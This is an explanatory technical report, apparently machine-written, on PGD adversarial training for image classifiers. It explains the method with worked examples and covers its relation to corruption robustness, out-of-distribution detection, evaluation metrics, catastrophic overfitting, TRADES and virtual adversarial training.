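# PGD adversarial training and its effects on corruption robustness and out-of-distribution detection

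## Attacked, corrupted and out-of-distribution images, and how robustness to each is measured

PGD adversarial training trains an image classifier on images that have been slightly changed to raise its error. Before each update of the classifier's weights, an inner loop of projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for such a change to each training image. Researchers developed the method in the 2010s as a defence against deliberate attacks. Others have since proposed it as a way to make classifiers robust to ordinary image damage, such as noise, blur and bad weather, and to improve the detection of images unlike anything in the training data. These three problems are separate and have their own test sets and measures, although "robustness" is often used for all of them.

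### Classifiers, softmax and loss

An image classifier is a function with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network, that maps an image to one of a fixed list of classes. Its input is a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. For each class k, the network computes a real number z_k, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, giving class k the probability exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier predicts "cat", the most probable class.

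The loss measures how bad that output is, given the true label. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the true class. Here it is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a horse. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters to lower the average loss over many labelled images. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed and use the gradient with respect to the image to change the image so that the loss increases.

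Softmax probabilities add up to 1 for any input, with no option for "none of these". A classifier of handwritten digits therefore divides all its probability among the ten digits even when the picture shows a bus, and it may give most of it to one digit. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to such a classifier and found that the highest class probability averaged 91%.

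### Three kinds of difficult image

An attacked image is an ordinary image x plus a perturbation δ computed to make a particular classifier fail. The perturbation radius, ε, limits the size of δ in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, uses radii of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet. With the usual 256 brightness levels, a radius of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight levels. The two CIFAR-10 limits are not equivalent, because changing all 3,072 values in an image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit.

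Corruptions are unintended changes to an image, such as sensor noise in poor light, blur from camera shake, or snow between the lens and the subject. They are often easy to see and much larger than an attack when measured in these norms, but they are unrelated to the model's weak points.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) image belongs to none of the classes in the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a picture of an apple or a mountain is OOD because neither is among the dataset's ten classes, which include airplane and truck. An OOD image can be clear and unaltered.

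Much of the literature describes attacked, corrupted and out-of-distribution images as shifts between training and test data. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define a covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images, P(x), that leaves the probability of each label given the image, P(y|x), unchanged. In a semantic shift, the test and training classes do not overlap. Corruption is a covariate shift, and a new class is a semantic shift. An attack resembles a covariate shift, except that the shifted images depend on the classifier under test.

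A classifier should still label a cat as a cat when the image has been attacked or shows a snowstorm. It should reject a picture of an apple, which belongs to none of the ten classes, by declining to answer or passing it to a person. Robustness to attack and corruption requires the output to stay stable when the pixels change, but that stability doesn't ensure that the output changes when the subject does, as OOD detection requires. For example, a classifier that gave "cat, 99%" throughout a wide neighbourhood of every cat photograph would withstand a good deal of noise, but might give the same 99% to a fox. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports a comparison in which AugMix, a data-augmentation method, more than halved the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but made OOD detection slightly worse.

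### Cases that strain the distinction

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced the standard corruption tests, acknowledges that fog often obscures the class and that the corruptions range from negligible to "pulverizing". The tests keep the original label regardless, so "dog" remains the only right answer for a photograph of a dog even when the fog is too thick for anyone to identify the animal. Fog that thick changes P(dog | image), so the shift is no longer purely covariate.

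Researchers who study OOD detection would disagree about this photograph. Under new-class detection, which Yang and colleagues call the classical approach, it is in-distribution because dogs were in the training data, so a detector should not flag it. Under failure detection, the detector should flag whatever the classifier gets wrong. *TrustLoRA* (2025) takes this approach, accepting only correctly classified images of known classes. The same foggy dog can then be in-distribution for one model and out-of-distribution for another. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large public benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue that a blurry dog is still a dog and that a human annotator would not call it unknown. This is persuasive as long as the annotator can see the dog. Once the dog is no longer visible, the most sensible output is probably a label with a low probability, but a count of correct labels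 doesn't take that probability into account.

The ordinary test of robustness to attack doesn't cover attacked images of unknown objects, because they have no correct class for the classifier to preserve. Suppose that an attacker alters an image of an apple, within 8/255, until a CIFAR-10 classifier gives "bird" a probability of 0.99. CIFAR-10 has no apple class, so the image should still be rejected, but the attack has prevented that. Zhang and colleagues warn that OOD detectors enlarge a system's attack surface and that attacks can easily compromise existing detectors. A classifier could keep its labels on known objects under attack and still have a detector that fails this way.

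Researchers also treat attacked images of known objects in more than one way. In the usual test, a classifier must give the original label, whereas *TASTE* (2026), a paper on OOD detection, includes attacked images among the shifts on which it evaluates detectors. Rejecting an attacked image is reasonable when the classifier would otherwise mislabel it. Researchers choose the attack radius so that the true class should survive any permitted change, but occasionally it doesn't. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best model and estimated that roughly 10% of images attacked at 8/255 no longer fit their labels. To score 100% on the usual test, a classifier would have to give those images labels that no longer fit.

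The boundary between known and new classes can also be unclear. Yang and colleagues observe that a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect separate animals from vehicles, so a cat could be either a new class or an unusual member of a known one. They also mention violins and violas, which human labellers confuse in photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) likens the problem to the sorites paradox, the puzzle of how many grains make a heap, and grades test images by their degree of semantic and covariate shift.

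### The test sets

ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, both from Hendrycks and Dietterich, are the standard tests of robustness to corruption. ImageNet-C uses the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10-C uses the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Each benchmark has 75 corrupted copies of its original images, one for each combination of 15 corruption types and five severities.

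| Group | Corruptions | Typical origin |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, the discrete nature of light, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, window glass, a moving camera |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | precipitation, ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG | lighting, stretching, enlargement, compression |

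Researchers can tune a method on four extra corruptions, one per group (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), without using the test corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, because a model fitted to them would look more robust than it is. Keeping the training data separate from the test corruptions is hard. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) point out that data-augmentation methods may overlap substantially with the corruptions in the test.

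Researchers test OOD detection by showing a classifier images from datasets that share none of its training classes. Zhang and colleagues sort these datasets into near and far sets. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show particular objects. The far sets are the handwritten digits of MNIST, the house numbers of SVHN, the surfaces of Textures and the scenes of Places365. They removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because these overlapped with the training classes. For ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. Similarity in meaning is hard to judge with 1,000 classes, so they grouped the ImageNet sets by how well detectors performed on them. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) adds "extreme" sets, such as digits shown to an ImageNet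 classifier, and synthetic images that test for weaknesses such as sensor failure.

Far out-of-distribution test sets can overstate how well a detector recognizes new classes. Their images differ from the training data in style and framing (covariate shift) as well as in class (semantic shift), and Yang and colleagues found that modern detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran a "full-spectrum" test, which adds corrupted and restyled images of known classes to the in-distribution test data, and most detectors did markedly worse on it.

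### Accuracy on clean, corrupted and attacked images

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Corruption accuracy is the share of corrupted images it labels correctly, averaged over the 15 corruptions and five severities. This estimates E_c[P(f(c(x)) = y)], the probability that the classifier f returns the true label y for an image x altered by a randomly drawn corruption c. Many papers instead report mean corruption error (mCE), for which lower is better. On ImageNet-C, mCE divides the error on each corruption by that of an older network, AlexNet, before averaging, so a score of 100 means the classifier does as badly as AlexNet, not that it mislabels every image.

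An average over corruption types can hide a gain on noise and a loss on fog. It also doesn't separate the accuracy a model loses to corruption from the errors it already makes on clean images. A classifier that drops from 95% on clean images to 75% on corrupted ones has the same corruption accuracy as one that drops from 80% to 75%, but it loses 20 points rather than 5.

Adversarial accuracy is stricter, because it counts an image only if the classifier labels it correctly under every perturbation within the radius. Checking them all is infeasible for a network of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the images still labelled correctly. As Croce and colleagues explain, the result is an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more errors. Their leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, each run only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly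 after the earlier ones. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy tends to be about one percentage point higher under a 40-step PGD attack than under AutoAttack. A figure for adversarial accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the norm, the radius and the attack. It also doesn't guarantee anything about corruption accuracy, because it measures the worst case among very small changes, and most corruptions change an image by much more than the radius allows.

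### Confidence and detection

Accuracy depends only on the predicted label. Calibration error concerns the probability attached to it. Of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it. To estimate the shortfall, they sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

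where n_b of the n predictions fall in bin b. Suppose that 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 40 have 0.70 and 0.60. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The formula does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A low value is also no proof of a useful classifier, since, as Kireev and colleagues remark, one that assigns equal probability to every class is perfectly calibrated.

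The simplest OOD detector also uses the classifier's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed scoring each image by its maximum softmax probability, the highest of the class probabilities, and accepting the image only if the score is above a threshold. They used the score to rank images rather than as a reliable probability. Their digit classifier gave noise an average score of 91%, but a real digit still scored higher than a noise image about 90% of the time. Later detectors use logits, internal features or gradients, so a detection result depends on both the classifier and the scoring method. For that reason, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) leaves OOD detection out of its comparison of image models, which covers adversarial robustness, corruption robustness and calibration, among other qualities.

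The 90% in the digit experiment is an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random in-distribution image gets a higher familiarity score than a random OOD image. For example, three in-distribution images with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 can be paired with two OOD images with scores of 0.7 and 0.5 in six ways. The in-distribution image scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

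FPR95 measures a detector's false positive rate at a single threshold. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images, and FPR95 is the share of OOD images it also accepts. With only three in-distribution images, the detector must accept all three to reach 95%, so the threshold drops to 0.6 and the detector also accepts one of the two OOD images, giving an FPR95 of 50%. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images flagged when the detector flags 95% of the OOD images. On the same five scores, the detector flags one of the three in-distribution images, giving an FPR95 of 33%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

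A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a poor FPR95. In one of Liang and colleagues' baseline tests, the maximum softmax probability of a CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUROC of 95.3% against cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures, but an FPR95 of 34.7%.

### One method for three ends

A single remedy might improve all of these figures, because classifiers pick up faint patterns, such as high-frequency texture, that go with a label in the training data but have little to do with the object. An attacker can forge such a pattern, blur can erase it, and an unfamiliar picture may contain it by accident. Zhang and colleagues suggest this last possibility as an explanation of why some kinds of data augmentation improve OOD detection. However, the inner loop searches only a tiny neighbourhood of each training image, and ordinary adversarial training includes no images of unknown classes. Hendrycks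 and colleagues write that adversarial training sharply degrades other measures of performance, and Kireev and colleagues found no consensus in the literature on whether it helps with corruptions. This report examines the claim that PGD adversarial training can nonetheless produce one classifier that keeps the label "cat" under attack and through noise and snow, and gives an apple a score low enough to reject.

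## How adversarial training with projected gradient descent works

Adversarial training aims to lower a classifier's loss on the most damaging version of each training image within the perturbation radius. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated this aim as a min-max problem:

min_θ E_{(x,y)∼D} [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

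Here θ denotes the classifier's weights. The image x and its label y come from the data distribution D, and E is the average over D, which training approximates with an average over the training set. L is the loss, and δ is the perturbation, with norm at most ε. The inner maximization is an attack on the current classifier, and the outer minimization trains the classifier against that attack.

If the highest loss within the radius is low enough for an image, no permitted perturbation can change its label. But that guarantee requires solving the inner problem exactly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that this is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Projected gradient descent approximates the solution.

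### One training step

The "descent" in the name is on the negative of the loss, which is the same as ascent on the loss. For each batch of images, training with N inner steps of size α runs as follows.

1. Draw a random starting perturbation δ for each image. In the ℓ∞ version, each entry of δ is a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Pass x + δ through the network and compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the image, holding the weights fixed.
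3. Add a step of size α to δ. The step is α × sign(g) in the ℓ∞ version and α × g/‖g‖₂ in the ℓ2 version.
4. Project δ back onto the permitted ball. In the ℓ∞ version, this means clipping each entry to the range from −ε to ε. In the ℓ2 version, it means shrinking δ to length ε if it has become longer. Then clip x + δ so that every pixel value stays between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been N steps.
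6. Compute the gradient of the loss at the final x + δ with respect to the weights, and update the weights to lower that loss.

With Π for the projection, steps 2 to 4 of the ℓ∞ version fit on one line:

δ ← Π[ δ + α × sign(∇_x L(θ, x + δ, y)) ]

The attack uses the sign of the gradient because the ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each pixel value separately. To raise the loss as fast as possible, it changes each value by the full amount allowed, however small that value's gradient is. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the combined size of the changes, so the step changes values more where the gradient is larger.

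For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. The steps add up to 14/255, enough to reach the edge of the ball from its centre and then move along it. They ran the loop once per image in each pass through the data, since each pass starts from a new random point.

One run could in principle stop at a poor local maximum. To see how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses, so it matters little which one the loop finds. They acknowledge that a rare, much higher maximum could still exist, but the experiment suggests that other gradient-based attacks would also struggle to find it.

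The weight update treats δ as fixed, although new weights would change the worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this if δ exactly maximizes the loss and the loss is smooth, because a small step against the loss gradient at x + δ then also lowers the maximum loss. Neither condition holds exactly, because PGD only approximates the maximum and common network units are not differentiable everywhere. In practice, the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training.

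A network also needs enough capacity to fit the perturbed images. Some of Mądry and colleagues' small networks predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD, even though they could learn to classify unaltered images accurately.

### A worked example

A two-input logistic classifier with weights w = (2, −1) and labels +1 and −1 gives the label +1 a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)). For the input x = (0.5, 0.2) with the label y = +1, the margin y(w·x) is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. A positive margin means a correct prediction, and the loss is ln(1 + exp(−margin)) = 0.371.

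The gradient of the loss with respect to x is (−0.62, 0.31), with signs (−1, +1). The attack should therefore lower the first input and raise the second. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, a step size of 0.04 and, for simplicity, a start at zero, the inner loop gives:

| Step | δ before clipping | δ after clipping | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.371 |
| 1 | (−0.04, 0.04) | (−0.04, 0.04) | 0.68 | 0.410 |
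| 2 | (−0.08, 0.08) | (−0.08, 0.08) | 0.56 | 0.452 |
| 3 | (−0.12, 0.12) | (−0.10, 0.10) | 0.50 | 0.474 |

The third step overshoots the radius, so the projection clips the point to the corner of the permitted square. Further steps end at the same corner. A random start at (0.03, −0.05) would also reach that corner, but in four steps.

The weight update then uses the perturbed input (0.4, 0.3). With a learning rate of 1, the weights become about (2.15, −0.89), and the lowest margin within the radius rises from 0.5 to 0.594. An ordinary update on the original input would have raised it to 0.581.

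### The linear case and the need for iteration

For a linear classifier, algebra can replace the inner loop. With a constant b added to w·x, the margin on the perturbed input is

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ).

Each input i contributes y w_i δ_i to the last term. With δ_i limited to the range from −ε to ε, the lowest possible contribution is −ε|w_i|. Adding these up gives

worst-case margin = ordinary margin − ε‖w‖₁,

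where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example this is 0.8 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.5, as the loop found. Under an ℓ2 limit, the worst perturbation points directly against the weights, and the penalty becomes ε‖w‖₂. The same radius of 0.1 would then leave a margin of 0.576.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the linear case to explain why tiny changes can fool a classifier. (Their printed formula has the right sign only for y = +1.) The penalty is a sum over all of an image's input values, so it grows with the size of the image. With 3,072 pixel values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a radius of 8/255, the penalty is 0.96, which is more than the margin in the worked example.

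Random noise of the same size does much less harm, because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. Training with random noise also gives much less protection against attacks than adversarial training. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network had an error rate of 17.9% under a one-step attack, compared with 86.2% for a network trained with random changes of plus or minus ε and 89.4% for a network trained with neither.

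The penalty also differs from ordinary weight decay, which adds a term that penalizes large weights to the loss. Here the penalty is applied inside the loss function, so its effect fades once the classifier is correct by a wide enough margin.

In a deep network, the gradient of the loss changes as the image changes, because units switch on and off. Suppose the loss along some direction rises until the perturbation reaches 0.03, then falls, and at 0.1 is lower than at the start. A single step of 0.1 jumps over the peak and makes the image easier to classify. Steps of 0.01 follow the rise and then stay near the peak, because the gradient reverses on the far side. Mądry and colleagues observed that, as the permitted perturbation size grew, successful perturbations were less and less aligned with the gradient at the original image, and some even pointed against it.

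### Choosing the norm, radius, steps and batch

The radius sets the strength of the attacks the classifier trains against. The usual radius on CIFAR-10, 8/255, suits defence against deliberate attacks. For robustness to corruptions, Kireev and colleagues tried ℓ∞ radii from 0.1/255 to 16/255 and concentrated on those around 1/255, or one brightness level. A model described only as "adversarially trained" could have been trained with a radius suited to either purpose.

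The norm determines how the change spreads over the image. Kireev and colleagues' main ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10 was 0.1, a fifth of the usual 0.5. An attack within that radius could change a single value by about 25 levels, but it could not change every value by even one level, because that would give an ℓ2 length of 0.22.

More inner steps usually produce a higher loss, but the gains shrink with each step. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. Training on CIFAR-10 commonly uses seven or ten.

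A training batch can also mix perturbed and unaltered images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the losses on the two kinds of image, while Mądry and colleagues trained only on perturbed images. Kireev and colleagues compared batches with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% perturbed images for ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10. On corrupted test images, training with 100% did about as well as with 75% and better than with the smaller shares, so they saw no benefit in mixing.

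Adversarial training with N inner steps needs N + 1 gradient computations per batch, one for each step and one for the weight update, while ordinary training needs only one. Seven-step training should therefore take about four times as much computation as one-step training and eight times as much as ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, measured 105 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10 with seven steps and 25 seconds with one, close to the predicted fourfold difference.

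The training schedule can matter even more. Mądry and colleagues' original code took 4,966 minutes, or almost three and a half days, on Wong and colleagues' hardware. With a different network, a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, seven-step training reached 45% adversarial accuracy in 17 minutes, and one-step training did so in 6.

"Free" adversarial training can also save time by computing the gradients for the image and the weights in the same backward pass. It repeats each batch several times so that the perturbation can build up while the weights change. In Wong and colleagues' comparison, it took as long as seven-step PGD once both used the faster techniques, because it needed 80 passes through the data and PGD needed only 10.

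### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of the full radius from the unaltered image:

δ = ε × sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds the exact worst case for a linear classifier, and for any other classifier whose loss gradient stays constant within the perturbation ball. Training deep networks with it can fail completely at larger radii. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network, trained with FGSM at radius 8/255, classified 95.1% of FGSM examples correctly but 0.0% of PGD examples. The same architecture trained with PGD reached 56.1% accuracy against FGSM and 45.8% against 20-step PGD.

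*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) had already reported a problem with FGSM training. An ImageNet model trained with FGSM was more accurate on images perturbed with FGSM (86% to 89%) than on unaltered ones (77%). The paper called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so a network can learn to recognize the label from the perturbation itself.

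Wong and colleagues called the sudden loss of robustness to PGD during one-step training "catastrophic overfitting". They found that a random start could prevent it at a perturbation limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training from a zero start ended with 0% accuracy under PGD. With a random start and a step of 10/255, it reached 46.1%, compared with 50.7% for seven-step training. A step of 16/255 caused catastrophic overfitting again.

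Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the collapse using gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the radius. It equals 1 if the gradient has the same direction throughout. Around the 23rd pass through CIFAR-10, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single pass. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

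A network can thus reduce its training loss by curving the loss surface so that the single step lands where the loss is low, as in the example with a peak at 0.03. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few FGSM perturbations lower the loss even before the collapse. Shallow networks can also fail this way. In a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the failure to one filter that had become an edge detector and amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

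Researchers have disagreed about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it exposes the network to perturbations from the whole ball, not only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation into a corner during training. Adversarial accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so the variety of perturbations does not seem to explain the benefit. They argued that a random start helps by making the average perturbation shorter. Consistent with this, plain FGSM with a smaller step of 7/255 did as well as FGSM with a random start when both stopped training before any collapse. The random start only postponed the collapse, and FGSM with a random start scored 0% at 10/255.

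*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the data. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. The training loss therefore did almost nothing to steer the optimizer back. A weak test can also fail to detect the problem, since accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed.

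*SORA* (2026) groups the many proposed remedies by strategy, such as adding noise or adapting the step size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, penalizes low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. Pan instead resets the weights to their running average when robustness on held-out images falls. This removed the collapse in all of Pan's runs with a specially designed one-step method, but it does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

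Some one-step methods now rival PGD training even at a perturbation size of 8/255. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) reports that PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.5% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, while several one-step methods came close to or exceeded 50% in a third to half the time.

At small radii, even plain FGSM is usually enough. The rise in loss that the gradient predicts is proportional to the radius, while the prediction error grows roughly with the square of the radius. Reducing the radius from 8/255 to 1/255 divides the predicted rise by 8 and the error by about 64, so a single step comes much closer to the true maximum. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that all the methods they compared were about equally robust up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training didn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255.

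Kireev and colleagues therefore used one step at small radii and ten-step PGD only at 8/255 and 10/255. One-step training took them 1.3 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.8 hours for ordinary training. Their small-radius results are for one-step adversarial training, which should be a close substitute for PGD at those radii.

### TRADES

The best-known variant of PGD adversarial training is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a classifier's error under attack into two parts. Some images are wrong even without an attack, while others are right but lie close enough to the boundary between classes for a permitted perturbation to change the label. TRADES has a term for each part:

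min_θ E_{(x,y)∼D} [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second compares the output on the perturbed image with the output on the unaltered image, rather than with the label. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the weight as β and the comparison as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For lists of probabilities p and q, KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k/q_k), which is zero when p and q are identical.

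The inner loop again uses PGD, but it now maximizes the difference between the two outputs. It cannot start exactly at the unaltered image, because the difference and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang, Xing and colleagues therefore first add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the image.

In the worked example, lowering the margin from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the probability of the true label from 0.690 to 0.622, a KL divergence of 0.010. With β = 6, the TRADES loss is 0.371 + 6 × 0.010 = 0.431. Raising the margin to 1.1 instead would give a divergence of 0.009. The search doesn't use the label, so it may end at either corner, depending on the random start.

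A larger weight on the second term increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy somewhat. In Zhang, Xing and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, raising this weight, 1/λ, from 0.1 to 5 increased adversarial accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% at a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255). With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.6% under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' model. The second term can also be used on unlabelled images because its target is the classifier's own output.

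## In what sense the inner loop is a self-supervised signal

A self-supervised signal is a training target made from the input or the model itself, without a human label. In rotation prediction, for example, a program rotates a photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and a network learns to predict the angle. The program chose the angle, so no one has to label the photograph. Other such tasks include solving jigsaw puzzles made from pieces of an image and filling in hidden patches. Researchers call these pretext tasks because their main purpose is to teach the network a good representation. A representation is a list of numbers (features) that the network's later layers compute from each image and that another classifier can reuse.

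PGD adversarial training partly resembles self-supervised learning. The inner loop computes a perturbation from the image and the current weights, training penalizes the harmful changes it causes in the output, and the features adapt. But ordinary PGD training uses the true label both to compute the perturbation and to train on the perturbed image, so only the perturbed input is self-generated.

### What the label does in ordinary PGD training

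The label affects the direction of the attack. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the list of class probabilities with 1 subtracted at the true class. If a classifier gives cat, dog and horse probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the gradient is (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09) under the label "cat" and (0.67, 0.24, −0.91) under the label "horse". The attack pushes the cat logit down under the label "cat" and up under the label "horse", so the same pixels and weights can give different perturbations.

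However, when the classifier already predicts the true class, its prediction can replace the label without changing the gradient. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) note that Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached nearly 100% adversarial accuracy on its training images. Late in such a run, an attack that uses the network's predictions should find almost the same perturbations as one that uses the labels.

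The label also sets the target. If the classifier mistakes an unaltered cat for a dog, PGD training pushes the output on the perturbed image towards "cat", and so away from the output on the original. It trains the classifier to be correct, and not just stable, everywhere within the radius. Uesato and colleagues separate the two requirements much as TRADES does, into error on unaltered images and instability, the share of images whose predicted class a permitted perturbation can change. Instability is the larger part of the error under attack. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 87% of test images correctly when they were unaltered and 46% under attack, so ordinary mistakes account for 13 points of its error under attack and instability for the other 41.

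The effect on the features is a weaker argument for the analogy, because all training shapes features. Random cropping also makes a new input from an old one and keeps the target the same, but a classifier trained on labelled crops is still supervised. The inner loop is literally a self-supervised signal only when the target also comes from the data or the model.

*Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) states that standard adversarial training, including TRADES, needs class labels to generate its attacks. This is true of PGD training, but the TRADES inner loop doesn't need labels because it compares two outputs of the classifier.

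### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, had removed the label from the attack two years before Mądry and colleagues published their work on PGD. Virtual adversarial training looks for the perturbation that most changes the classifier's output p(x), whatever the right answer is:

δ = argmax_{‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε} KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

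The weight update then lowers the same divergence while holding p(x) fixed, so the perturbed output moves towards the original one. The current output serves as a "virtual" label, which gives the method its name. Labelled images also contribute an ordinary classification loss.

As in TRADES, the gradient of the divergence is zero at the unaltered image, so *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) uses second derivatives instead. For a small δ, the divergence is about ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, so the worst direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. The algorithm approximates this eigenvector by taking a random step of length 10⁻⁶, computing the gradient there and rescaling it to length ε. Further rounds improve the approximation, but one was enough in the paper's experiments. The method is therefore closer to one-step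 training than to PGD, and it takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

In the two-input classifier of the previous section, with weights (2, −1), the worst direction lies along the line of the weights. A label-based ℓ2 attack moves the input along the same line, and the label only determines which of the two directions hurts the true class. Without the label, both directions are almost equally bad, each giving a divergence of about 0.005 at a radius of 0.1.

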